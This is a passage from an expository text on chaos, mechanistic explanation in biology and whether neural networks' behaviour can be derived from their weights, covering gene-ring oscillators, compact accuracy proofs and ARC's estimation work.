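However, each step also doubles any error in θ. If someone knows θ to within 10⁻¹⁰, the error after 33 steps can be 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 0.86, large enough to make the prediction worthless. Measuring θ a thousand times more accurately gains only about ten steps. Rounding errors have the same effect. Cook (2013), in *exact chaos*, ran a step-by-step program and the formula from the same starting values on an ordinary computer. Their results still agreed after 40 steps but were almost completely unrelated by step 55. A far more precise calculation showed that, at 45 steps, the formula was only slightly more accurate than the program.

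If the rule is 2x(1 − x) instead, the sequence from 0.3 goes 0.42, 0.4872, 0.4997 and keeps getting closer to 0.5. Wolfram Science's *[Reduced formulas in] continuous systems*, a note to Wolfram's book, gives an exact formula for this rule too, and adds that such formulas seem to be rare. Prediction is easy here because small errors shrink, and whether they shrink or grow matters much more than whether there is a formula.

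Chaos and irreducibility are therefore separate obstacles. We know the R pentomino's starting state exactly but have no short cut for predicting its later states. There is a short cut for 4x(1 − x), but nobody can measure a starting state precisely enough to use it for long. We can still make some predictions, such as that for almost every starting value, x spends a third of its time below 0.25 in the long run. The doubling of the angle also explains why two sequences that start almost together soon separate, so the behaviour is well understood even where it is unpredictable.

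### Organisations and revolutions

Lohse considers whether obstacles like these make societies unpredictable in principle. One argument, from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, is that outsiders cannot know enough about an organisation's internal structures or the minds of its members. How a company reacts to a new tax, for example, depends on structures that its earlier decisions created. Lohse answers that researchers can study an organisation's records and interview its staff, and that they seldom try to predict behaviour from mental states anyway. They rely on observed conduct, social roles and patterns that recur across organisations. With these they can make rough predictions that are better than chance, but they cannot forecast what a company will do on a given day.

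The argument from chaos is stronger. In November 1989 an East German party spokesman improvised an answer at a press conference, and the Berlin Wall opened that night. The philosopher Achim Stephan treats this as a case of a tiny cause changing the course of whole political systems. A being with perfect knowledge could still calculate the outcome of a deterministic chaotic process, but Lohse grants that real chaos would be an insurmountable barrier to human prediction. He objects that nobody has shown that societies are chaotic in the technical sense. Showing this would take a mathematical model in which arbitrarily small differences grow rapidly, and good enough data to test it. In the Berlin case it is not even clear whether the system is East Germany, both German states or the whole of Cold War Europe. Economists still dispute whether stock markets are chaotic, although the data on them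 are far better.

Lohse does not claim to have shown that societies are free of chaos. He acknowledges that his standard for successful prediction is fairly low, and a prediction that met it would have been little help to someone who wanted to know in October 1989 when the Wall would open. But he is right that a dramatic story about a small cause is poor evidence of unpredictability in principle. The same events would have surprised everyone even if the only obstacle to predicting them had been a lack of knowledge about East Germany.

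## How a mechanism explains what its separate parts do not reveal

Computational irreducibility and chaos can make a system unpredictable even to someone who knows every rule it follows. Biologists usually start out knowing less than that. They study molecules in a test tube, then have to find out what thousands of different molecules do together in a cell. When they succeed, they usually present the result as a mechanism.

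### Taking a system apart and putting it back together

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) describe mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting to finishing conditions. One of their examples is how one nerve cell signals to another. The first cell releases molecules called neurotransmitters, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Their organisation includes where the entities are, and when and how fast they act. For example, the two cells must be close enough for the molecules to cross the gap.

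Machamer and colleagues argue that describing a mechanism explains the phenomenon, if the description has no gaps. If A leads to B but nobody can say what A does to bring B about, the explanation is incomplete. Unlike Hempel, they do not require a law, and they point out that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Biologists can still say that changing a particular DNA base would give a protein that binds more tightly, which is the kind of dependence Woodward looks for in an explanation.

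Research on the body clock, whose history Bechtel and Abrahamsen trace in *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, shows how biologists find a mechanism. The phenomenon is a rhythm of about 24 hours that continues even when an animal has no cues to the time of day. To break the system down into parts, Ronald Konopka induced mutations in fruit flies and looked for abnormal rhythms. He found flies with short rhythms, long rhythms and no rhythm, and traced all three to one gene, which he named *period*, or *per*.

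The next step was to locate the activities. In 1990 Hardin, Hall and Rosbash showed that the amount of *per* messenger RNA, the working copy of the gene, rises and falls daily. The amount of PER, the protein that cells make from it, follows about eight hours later. They proposed that PER enters the cell's nucleus and inhibits its own gene. Researchers then had to recompose the mechanism by working out whether these parts, arranged this way, would sustain a daily rhythm. Bechtel and Abrahamsen say this step is harder than taking the system apart and tends to begin later.

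### When the arrangement matters

For some properties, recomposing a system takes almost no work. In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, Wimsatt (2006) calls a property of a whole aggregative if it passes four tests:

- It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
- Adding or removing parts changes only its value.
- It stays the same when someone divides the parts into groups and reassembles them.
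- The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

Mass passes all four tests, but very few other properties do. Ideal amplifiers connected in a row seem to pass, because their total amplification is the product of the separate amplifications in any order. Real amplifiers have limits, so their order can matter. Suppose amplifier A multiplies a voltage by 10 but cannot put out more than 5 volts, and amplifier B doubles the voltage. If an input of 0.4 volts goes through A first, it becomes 4 volts and then 8. If it goes through B first, it becomes 0.8 volts, and A then raises it only to 5.

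Wimsatt counts any failure of the tests as emergence, and he sees no conflict between this kind of emergence and mechanistic explanation. An electronic oscillator needs a resistor, a capacitor, an inductor and a voltage source. None of these produces the circuit's oscillation alone, but engineers can calculate its frequency from the components and how they are connected. Such emergence is extremely common, and even the three-unit XOR network has it, so the tests are more useful for diagnosis than for deciding whether a system is emergent. A failed test indicates which feature of the organisation an explanation has to include.

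### Two ways to fail Broad's test

In *Emergence and Its Place in Nature* (2005), Boogerd, Bruggeman and colleagues sought a stronger kind of emergence that is still compatible with mechanistic explanation. They argue that Broad's criterion treats two different failures of deduction as one. A property meets their "vertical" condition if nobody can explain it even from how the parts behave inside the whole. It meets their "horizontal" condition if nobody can deduce how the parts behave inside the whole from how they behave alone or in other wholes. They argue that the properties of living cells sometimes meet the horizontal condition but never the vertical one.

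Whether a system's behavior counts as emergent depends on which other systems people may study to predict it. Nearly everything is emergent if they may study only isolated parts, but nearly nothing is if they may study systems at least as complex as the one in question, because those can include close copies of it or contain the system itself. Boogerd and colleagues therefore allow only simpler systems, such as mutants that lack a gene or computer models of part of a cell.

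Their argument starts with enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. How tightly an enzyme binds a substance is the same in a test tube as in a cell. But how much faster it works when it gets slightly more of the substance depends on how much is already there. For a simple enzyme whose product is quickly removed, the percentage increase in its rate for a 1% increase in the substance is

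ε = 1 / (1 + X/K)

where X is the substance's concentration and K is a constant that measures binding. At a tenth of K, the enzyme works about 0.9% faster. At ten times K it is nearly saturated and works only about 0.09% faster.

In a cell, the concentration X depends on what all the other enzymes are doing. Boogerd and colleagues call ε a component property because the enzyme has a definite value of it only as a component of a system in a particular state. An experimenter can reproduce that value in a test tube by supplying the right concentration. But if that concentration comes from measurements of the whole cell, the experimenter has reconstructed the part's behaviour from knowledge of the whole rather than predicted it.

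Their clearest example is a pathway in which three enzymes convert a substance first into X₁, then into X₂, and then into an end product. If an experimenter holds X₂ constant, X₁ returns to its steady level after a small disturbance. If the experimenter holds X₁ constant instead, X₂ does the same. When both can vary, small deviations u₁ and u₂ from the steady levels follow

du₁/dt = a·u₁ + b·u₂
du₂/dt = c·u₁ + d·u₂

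Here a and d are negative, because each half of the pathway is stable alone, while b and c describe how the halves affect each other. The whole pathway is unstable if b × c is greater than a × d. With a = d = −1, b = 2 and c = 1, for example, deviations grow roughly like e^(0.41t). Two halves that each return to their steady levels alone can therefore drive each other away from those levels when joined. Boogerd and colleagues add that the simplest system that can oscillate in this way has three changing substances.

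### Genes in a ring

A model of genes that switch one another off shows this more vividly. Suppose that several identical genes form a ring, and each one makes a protein that represses the next gene. If xᵢ is the concentration of protein i, then

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + α / (1 + xᵢ₋₁ⁿ)

The first term is the rate at which protein i breaks down, which is proportional to its amount. The second is its rate of production, which equals α when its repressor, the previous protein, is absent and falls as that protein accumulates. The exponent n sets how sharply production falls.

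In one steady state, all the proteins have the same concentration x, where x = α/(1 + xⁿ). To find out whether it is stable, imagine nudging each concentration by a small amount uᵢ. The nudges then follow

duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ − g·uᵢ₋₁, where g = n·xⁿ / (1 + xⁿ)

Here g is the strength of repression at the steady state. For a ring of N genes, this equation has N eigenvalues, λ = −1 − g·e^(2πik/N) for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1. Each eigenvalue has a pattern of nudges that changes over time as e^(λt). The pattern dies away if the real part of λ is negative and grows if the real part is positive. It oscillates if λ has an imaginary part.

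| Genes | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 − g | Always settles |
| 2 | −1 − g and −1 + g | Becomes a switch when g exceeds 1 |
| 3 | −1 − g and −1 + g/2 ± i(√3/2)g | Starts to oscillate when g exceeds 2 |

When n is 3, g = 2 gives x³ = 2, so x is about 1.26 and α = x(1 + x³) is about 3.78. A ring of three oscillates when α is above this value. If n is 2 or less, g is always below 2, so the steady state is stable however large α is.

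With n = 3 and α = 10, a single gene that represses itself settles at a concentration of about 1.70. When two genes repress each other, one protein settles at about 10 and the other at about 0.01, and the starting concentrations determine which is which. In a ring of three genes, the concentrations rise and fall in turn and never settle, unless they start exactly equal. Biologists have built rings like this in bacteria.

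The gene is the same in all three cases. Someone who had seen it only alone and in a pair would have seen it settle every time, with no hint of an oscillation. Cutting the ring of three would not help either, because if an experimenter holds one protein constant, the other two settle. These observations don't show what happens when three genes form a closed ring, or how strongly each gene responds at the concentrations found there. With that knowledge, the oscillation has an ordinary mechanistic explanation.

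The example also shows a weakness in Boogerd and colleagues' argument. Suppose someone measures how fast an isolated gene makes its protein at every concentration of repressor, and learns that three such genes form a ring. They can then calculate x, g and the eigenvalues without observing a ring of three. The concentration follows from the equations, so nobody has to measure it in the whole system. Boogerd and colleagues themselves say that the properties of isolated enzymes are enough to determine everything a bacterium can do.

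The oscillation therefore meets the horizontal condition only if "how the parts behave alone" means how they have been seen to behave, not how they would respond to every possible input. Boogerd and colleagues deny that their kind of emergence is merely epistemological, since they do not assume that anyone is ignorant of a cause or a theory. Whether a conclusion follows from a given set of facts is indeed objective, but someone has to choose the set, as Hempel and Oppenheim argued when they made emergence relative to a list of attributes. In practice, biologists rarely know how every part of a cell would respond in every condition, so they still cannot assume that a whole will settle because its parts do.

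### Why the clock needed equations

The feedback in the proposed body clock, where *per* represses itself, passes through several stages, unlike the feedback in the ring of one, which seems to count against the proposal. The cell has to copy the gene into messenger RNA, make PER from the RNA and move PER into the nucleus, and each stage delays the feedback. One can imagine PER building up, shutting down its gene and breaking down until the gene starts again. But as Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out, many processes that oscillate at first eventually settle, and nobody can tell just by imagining the loop whether this one will.

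Even early simulations were misleading. In 1965 Brian Goodwin modelled a gene whose protein produces a repressor of the same gene. From simulations on an analog computer, he concluded that the model could keep oscillating if two or three repressor molecules acted together. Griffith showed in 1968 that it would take about nine, which biologists thought unrealistic.

Comparison with the gene ring shows why n has to be so large in Goodwin's model. In a loop of three stages that all break down at the same rate, an oscillation grows only if the product of the three stages' strengths exceeds 8. In the ring, each stage has strength g, so g has to exceed 2. In Goodwin's model, only one stage is a repression, and the other two each have a strength of 1. The repression's strength therefore has to exceed 8, and because it is always less than n, n has to exceed 8 too.

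Models can oscillate with more realistic values of n if other steps are nonlinear too, such as the breakdown of the molecules. In 1995 Albert Goldbeter published a five-equation model of the *per* loop. With some plausible parameter values it kept up a 24-hour rhythm, and with others it settled to a steady state. When he varied the maximum rate at which PER breaks down, the period ranged from 19.3 to 64 hours. He suggested that changes like this might explain Konopka's flies with short and long rhythms.

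Bechtel and Abrahamsen call this combination a dynamic mechanistic explanation. Researchers use experiments to identify the parts and what they do, and a mathematical model to show how the whole behaves over time. Some of the model's variables and terms correspond to those parts and activities. Goldbeter's equation for *per* messenger RNA, for example, has one term for the RNA's production, which PER inhibits, and another for its breakdown.

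The same approach helped explain how clock cells work together in mammals. When David Welsh separated neurons taken from the part of the brain that controls daily rhythms, their periods ranged from 21.25 to 26.25 hours, although whole animals keep very regular time. Researchers later identified a small protein, VIP, as the likely signal that synchronises the neurons. Gonze and colleagues simulated 1,000 slightly different Goodwin oscillators that all responded to the average level of VIP. The oscillators' periods varied widely without this response, but they synchronised when it was strong enough.

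### Does the simulation do the explaining?

Issad and Malaterre (2015), in *Are Dynamic Mechanistic Explanations Still Mechanistic?*, object that explanations like Goldbeter's get their explanatory force from mathematics. An ordinary mechanistic explanation, they say, describes the mechanism and then gives a causal story that ends with the phenomenon. Such a story can explain part of what insulin does. Insulin binds to a receptor on a fat cell, the receptor activates a chain of proteins inside the cell, and these proteins release glucose transporters, which move to the cell's surface and let glucose in.

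A causal story is not enough to explain the exact curve of glucose uptake over several hours. The curve depends on feedback between the whole body, the fat tissue and the receptors, so researchers write dozens of equations and solve them on a computer. Issad and Malaterre accept that each equation has a causal interpretation, but think that the causal story ends once someone starts solving them, for example by calculating eigenvalues. In their view, the curve is explained by the mathematical guarantee that it follows from the model.

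The eigenvalues of the gene ring have a causal interpretation. If protein 1 fluctuates slightly around its steady level, gene 2 responds in the opposite direction, but protein 2 lags behind because it takes time to build up and break down. The faster the fluctuation, the longer the lag as a fraction of a cycle and the weaker the response. Three repressions reverse the fluctuation three times, so without any lag it would return inverted. To reinforce itself, it has to lag by half a cycle around the ring, or a sixth of a cycle per gene. At that speed, each protein responds only half as strongly as it would to a slow change. Each repression therefore has to be strong enough to double a slow change just to keep the oscillation going, which is why the threshold for g is 2.

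The same reasoning explains why smaller rings do not oscillate. In a ring of two genes, the two repressions cancel, so a disturbance reinforces itself without any lag and grows in one direction, which produces a switch. A single gene that represses itself would have to lag by half a cycle to oscillate, but it can never lag by more than a quarter of a cycle.

Solving equations numerically is even closer to a causal story, because at each small step in time the computer works out how the current amount of each molecule affects the amounts of the others. A person cannot follow millions of these steps, but they trace the mechanism's own interactions, much as the history of the cells does for Bedau's gliders. Issad and Malaterre are right that such a run may not give anyone a causal story they can tell, and that researchers who report only the final curve show that it follows from the mechanism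 but not why.

Brigandt, in *Explanation of Molecular Processes without Tracking Mechanism Operation*, shows that mathematical analysis can answer questions that no single simulation run can. For example, a cell that has begun to destroy itself continues even if the signal that started the process disappears. To find out why, Legewie and colleagues analysed the possible steady states of a model of the proteins involved. Once the signal pushes the model past a certain point, the model stays in the self-destructive state even if the signal falls to zero. When the researchers removed one of the feedbacks between the proteins, the process became reversible in the model. The analysis explains the irreversibility by showing what it depends on, without following a cell's molecules from moment to moment.

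The objection is partly correct. A step-by-step story is not the only way to explain how a mechanism behaves, because some explanations rest on mathematical facts about all its possible states. But the mathematics explains a cell only if the equations describe what the cell's parts actually do. Issad and Malaterre accept this, since the broader category they propose, "causally interpreted model explanations", requires a causal interpretation as well as a derivation. Their remaining disagreement with Bechtel and Abrahamsen is largely about how widely to use the word "mechanistic".

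Goldbeter's model illustrates why the causal interpretation matters. It showed that a loop in which PER inhibits its own gene after a delay could produce a 24-hour rhythm, but PER turned out to lack the region it would need to bind to DNA and do this directly. In mammals, PER combines with another protein, CRY, and together they remove a pair of proteins that switch the gene on. Only experiments could show how cells carry out the inhibition that the model simulated.

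## Whether a network's behaviour can be derived from its weights

Engineers who study a trained network already know they have the right equations, unlike biologists who model a cell. Even so, Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that knowing how each of a network's neurons (units) behaves gives nobody an analytical method for working out what the whole network will do. He compares networks to cellular automata and suggests that something like Bedau's weak emergence may apply to them.

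Havlík makes this claim about both untrained and trained networks. He thinks the only way to find out which abilities an untrained network will acquire is to train it. For a trained network, he says that even a detailed description of what every neuron does gives no satisfactory way to deduce the network's ability to generalise, either in principle or in practice. Whether he is right about trained networks depends on what one is trying to derive.

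The easiest thing to derive from a network's weights is its output for one input, because running the network is enough. It is harder to establish a fact about all or most inputs, such as how often the network is right. Running the network on every input is rarely possible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, for example, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words. People may also want an account they can use, for example to predict which changes to the input would make the network fail, and a computer might establish a fact about every input without providing one.

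### One neuron

Suppose a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights 3 and 4, and outputs max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂). Each input comes independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum then also follows a bell curve with mean 0, and its standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The unit turns the negative half of this curve into zeros. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of the result is σ/√(2π), so the unit's average output is

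5/√(2π) ≈ 1.995

We can calculate this number from the weights without running the unit. The alternative is sampling, which means drawing many random inputs and averaging the outputs. With 10,000 samples the typical error is about 0.03, and making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. We can also use the formula to predict how changing the weights would affect the average. Doubling both weights would double it, while changing them to 5 and 0 would leave it the same. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) traces formulas like this one back at least to work by Frey and Hinton in 1999.

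Adding more units side by side causes no difficulty. If a network's output is a weighted sum of a thousand such units, its average is the same weighted sum of their averages.

### Why more layers make it harder

The calculation becomes harder when one layer feeds another. Suppose the first layer computes max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), and a unit in the second layer outputs the first minus the second, or zero if that is negative. The difference no longer follows a bell curve, since it is exactly zero whenever both inputs are negative. Approximating it with a bell curve that has the correct mean of 0 and standard deviation of 0.826 gives an average output of 0.329. We can find the true average by splitting the inputs into cases. When x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative, the output is x₁, which contributes 0.199 to the average. When both are positive and x₁ is larger, the output is x₁ − x₂, which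 contributes 0.083. The output is zero in all other cases, so the true average is 0.282.

Each case is a region of inputs in which the network computes a single linear formula, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. For example, two units are enough to compute

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, f(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the result into an identical layer gives two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number of peaks. A 20-layer network has only 40 units, but its graph has 1,048,576 straight pieces.

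A network with 100 layers would have too many pieces to check one by one, but its average output can be derived without checking them. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average output is exactly ½ at any depth. This is because each layer stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it in half, which leaves the values evenly spread for the next layer.

Other networks probably have no shortcut. Suppose every input is 0 or 1, and a unit computes max(0, b − a − c). It outputs 1 only when b is 1 and both a and c are 0, which is exactly when the condition "a or not-b or c" fails. We can give every condition in a long list a unit of this kind and have the output unit compute max(0, 1 − the number of failures). The resulting network has only two layers of units, and it outputs 1 exactly when the input meets every condition. Deciding whether such an input exists is the satisfiability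 problem, which is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect no method that is fast in every case. Finding the average output over random inputs means counting the solutions, which is generally even harder.

### Proving that a network is accurate

These examples leave open whether trained networks have useful short cuts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for some in 151 small transformers that they had trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Transformers, the design behind most language models, use a step called attention, which sets how much each item in the input contributes to the result. Each of these small transformers had only one attention step.

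Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. If the input contains 5, 10, 62 and 63, for instance, 63 gets about 77% of the attention and 62 gets nearly all the rest, so 63 should receive the highest score.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and running them all gives the exact accuracy. To avoid this, Gross and colleagues first proved that they needed to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, the network is right on the input 5, 10, 63, 20 if it is right on every input that contains 63, ends in 20 and has at most one other different number, either 5 or 10. This works because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot do more harm than the worst of them would do alone.

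They then tried to shorten the proof further with 100 strategies that use more of the explanation. For example, they treated all numbers well below the largest as equivalent, and assumed that the network received whichever of them was most likely to cause a mistake. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
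| Run every input | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also treat small numbers as equivalent | 70.2% | About 2 million |
| Also simplify the attention weights and the path that bypasses attention | 28.3% | About 2 million |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to allow for the worst case of anything it leaves out. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which could change a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random and independent, they typically add up to about 0.1 at most, but a proof that doesn't use information about the signs has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several weight matrices separately. The guaranteed limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude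 larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

### What a short proof says about understanding

Running a network on every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding of the network. A tight bound is therefore impressive only if it also takes little computation, because a shorter proof needs some reason to treat many inputs alike. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly recommends compact proofs as a way to test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

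Turning an explanation of a network into a proof about its accuracy can expose gaps that other tests miss. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned one explanation into a proof, it guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%. They could not get a useful bound from the other explanation either, because it left out how the middle layer works.

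Their own explanation identifies a symmetry. In an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly, the score for a candidate answer z to the pair x and y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. This combination leaves every object in place exactly when z is correct. One run is therefore enough to determine the idealised network's performance on all 14,400 pairs. The proof then limits how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer leads by more than that difference in the idealised network, the real network must also choose it.

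This took about a third as long as running every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did depart from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the units it requires. Interventions had not revealed this kind of problem. When the team repeated an earlier set of interventions on a network that could not have worked as the older explanation described, the results were still in the same direction as those that had seemed to support that explanation.

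A weak bound is less informative, because a clumsy proof may produce one even when the explanation is right. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example. Its networks add two numbers a and b on a clock with 59 hours, and score each possible answer c roughly in proportion to cos(k(a + b − c)) for a few values of k. The score is highest when c is correct. The middle layer receives waves with half the required angle, k(a + b)/2, and has to double that angle. The only way earlier researchers had confirmed this doubling was by running every input.

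Yip and colleagues explained the doubling with an integral, where ReLU(x) means max(0, x):

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron supplies the area of one thin rectangle under this curve, and the network adds up the rectangles. In the network they studied most closely, the sum differed from the true integral by only 3% to 5%. But the upper bound they could prove on this error without running every input was 48% to 70%, because they did not know how to account efficiently for errors in neighbouring rectangles that partly cancel.

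Even a short, exact proof shows only that someone understands the property it proves. The folding argument explains why the average output of the 20-layer network is ½, but nobody could use it to find the output for x = 0.3.

### Estimating behaviour without samples

A proof has to allow for the worst case, but often a good estimate is enough. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has been looking for ways to deduce such estimates from a network's weights. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposed that every network has a short explanation that makes such an estimate at least as accurate, on average, as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC calls these estimates "mechanistic", although it expects that the explanations behind them could be as long as the network itself and that no human could read them.

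In one of ARC's examples, a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The disaster has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so detecting it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC applied the idea to networks with random weights, as networks have before training. Their method describes the values in each layer by statistics called cumulants and calculates how each layer changes them. The first two orders are the means and the covariances, which measure how values vary and how they vary together. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. In the two-layer example above, the mean and standard deviation gave an estimate of 0.329. Adding the fourth-order cumulant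 lowers it to about 0.313, closer to the true 0.282. The method is much more accurate on wide random networks, because each unit adds up so many small contributions that the total is close to a bell curve.

For a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough. The proof covers units with polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used the usual max(0, x). With 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers (those between input and output) and by 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, adding fourth-order cumulants made the method worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations; in actual running time, the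 method is often slower than sampling because nobody has yet optimised the program.

The advantage is larger for rare events. In one test, the available computation would have allowed 5,695 samples, which are almost useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than one in 5,695. The method's error was below 30% of the true probability even for events 100 times rarer than that.

These results count against the general claim that the behaviour of a whole network can be derived from its neurons only by running it. ARC can estimate the average output of a wide random network, which is a property of the whole, from the weights without running the network on any inputs. But random networks do nothing useful, and the method has good guarantees only on average over random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order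 departures from a bell curve important, and that the method does not identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to collect this information step by step during training.

### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026 ARC published a collection of very small trained networks to show how difficult it is to derive a network's behaviour from its weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* discusses in most detail the networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

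The smallest network has 10 weights and has to find the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. ARC showed that its choice depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers whose values vary across six regions of inputs. In four regions the network is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong only when the two inputs are almost equal. ARC calculated from this that the network should make a mistake about once in 13,000 times, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

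ARC also applied a stricter standard, which counts how many bits of surprising fact must be checked in an explanation, such as the fact that a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal. An explanation is complete if this total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. The total here was about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for the amount of selection.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries that let it check fewer regions, and it roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands the network.

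This approach failed on a network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what some of its 16 hidden units do. One holds roughly the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and another holds how much the most recent number raised that maximum. Others hold the maximum with a different number left out. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, although it needs 22 hidden units. But most of the trained network's other units have many strong connections and do not obviously correspond to anything in the handmade one. ARC could not use what it had learned to estimate the network's accuracy well, and said that doing as well as sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

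Language models are far larger. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks an explanation very likely exists, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising computation they have studied. But he thinks it more likely than not that finding explanations for networks is much harder than training them.

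Havlík's claim therefore fairly describes what anyone can currently do with large trained networks, but it is poorly supported as a claim about what is possible in principle. The 10-parameter network is a trained, nonlinear system, and ARC deduced from its weights how often it fails and on which inputs. Havlík offers no argument that such deductions become impossible at some size rather than just harder.

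### How hard it is to find a circuit

Complexity theory might provide such an argument. Many researchers try to explain a network by finding a circuit, a small part of it that carries out a particular computation. A circuit is sufficient for an input if the network gives the same output with everything else removed. Even a network with 100 units has about 10³⁰ sets of units to try.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analysed many versions of the circuit search problem for networks made of simple layers. They proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is intractable even for a single input, assuming standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP. Many versions stay hard even when features of the network or the circuit are restricted, and many have no fast method that guarantees a good approximation.

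Some less ambitious searches are easy. Suppose a network has 1,000 units, and we remove them in a fixed order. The complete network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so at some point removing one more unit must make the output wrong. Testing the network with half the units gone shows us a half of the order that contains such a point, and we can keep halving that range until we find it, which takes about ten tests. The result is a sufficient circuit with at least one necessary unit, but it may also contain hundreds of unnecessary ones, so it could be a poor explanation. Researchers have continued to look for stronger guarantees, which are the subject of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

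The hardness results concern the worst case, and one can prove them by constructing networks that encode logical puzzles, like the satisfiability network above. Networks trained on photographs or text do not necessarily resemble these constructions. An explanation also does not have to use the smallest possible circuit.

However, no theorem shows that trained networks are easy to analyse. Training selects weights for their outputs, whether or not anyone can analyse them, and a network could learn a computation designed to be hard to reverse, such as part of a cipher. The 432-parameter network is better evidence of difficulty than the worst-case theorems are, because ordinary training produced it and researchers failed to explain it despite substantial effort. Their failure does not show that it has no explanation.

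## Abilities that appear suddenly in training and are explained afterwards

ARC's researchers failed to explain a 432-parameter network even though they had all its weights. Before training, there are no final weights to study, so engineers have to predict a network's abilities from its design, training data and training procedure. They may be unable to predict from these that a network will learn to add, yet be able to explain from the finished weights how it adds.

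A full specification of a training run, including the random starting weights and the order of the examples, determines the final weights, because repeating the same arithmetic gives the same result. If Havlík is right that nobody can find out what a network will learn without training it, then learned abilities are weakly emergent, and the training run is the simulation needed to derive them.

Developers can estimate a large language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, before training it. Loss usually falls smoothly as model size and training data increase, so developers can fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the losses of small models and extend it to a larger one. But the loss is an average over a great deal of text, so they can't infer much from it about which tasks the larger model will be able to do.

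### Jumps with scale

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed 137 such abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

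Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has four digits, that a model gets each digit right with probability q, and that its errors are independent. It then gets the whole answer right with probability q⁴:

| Accuracy on each digit | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13% |
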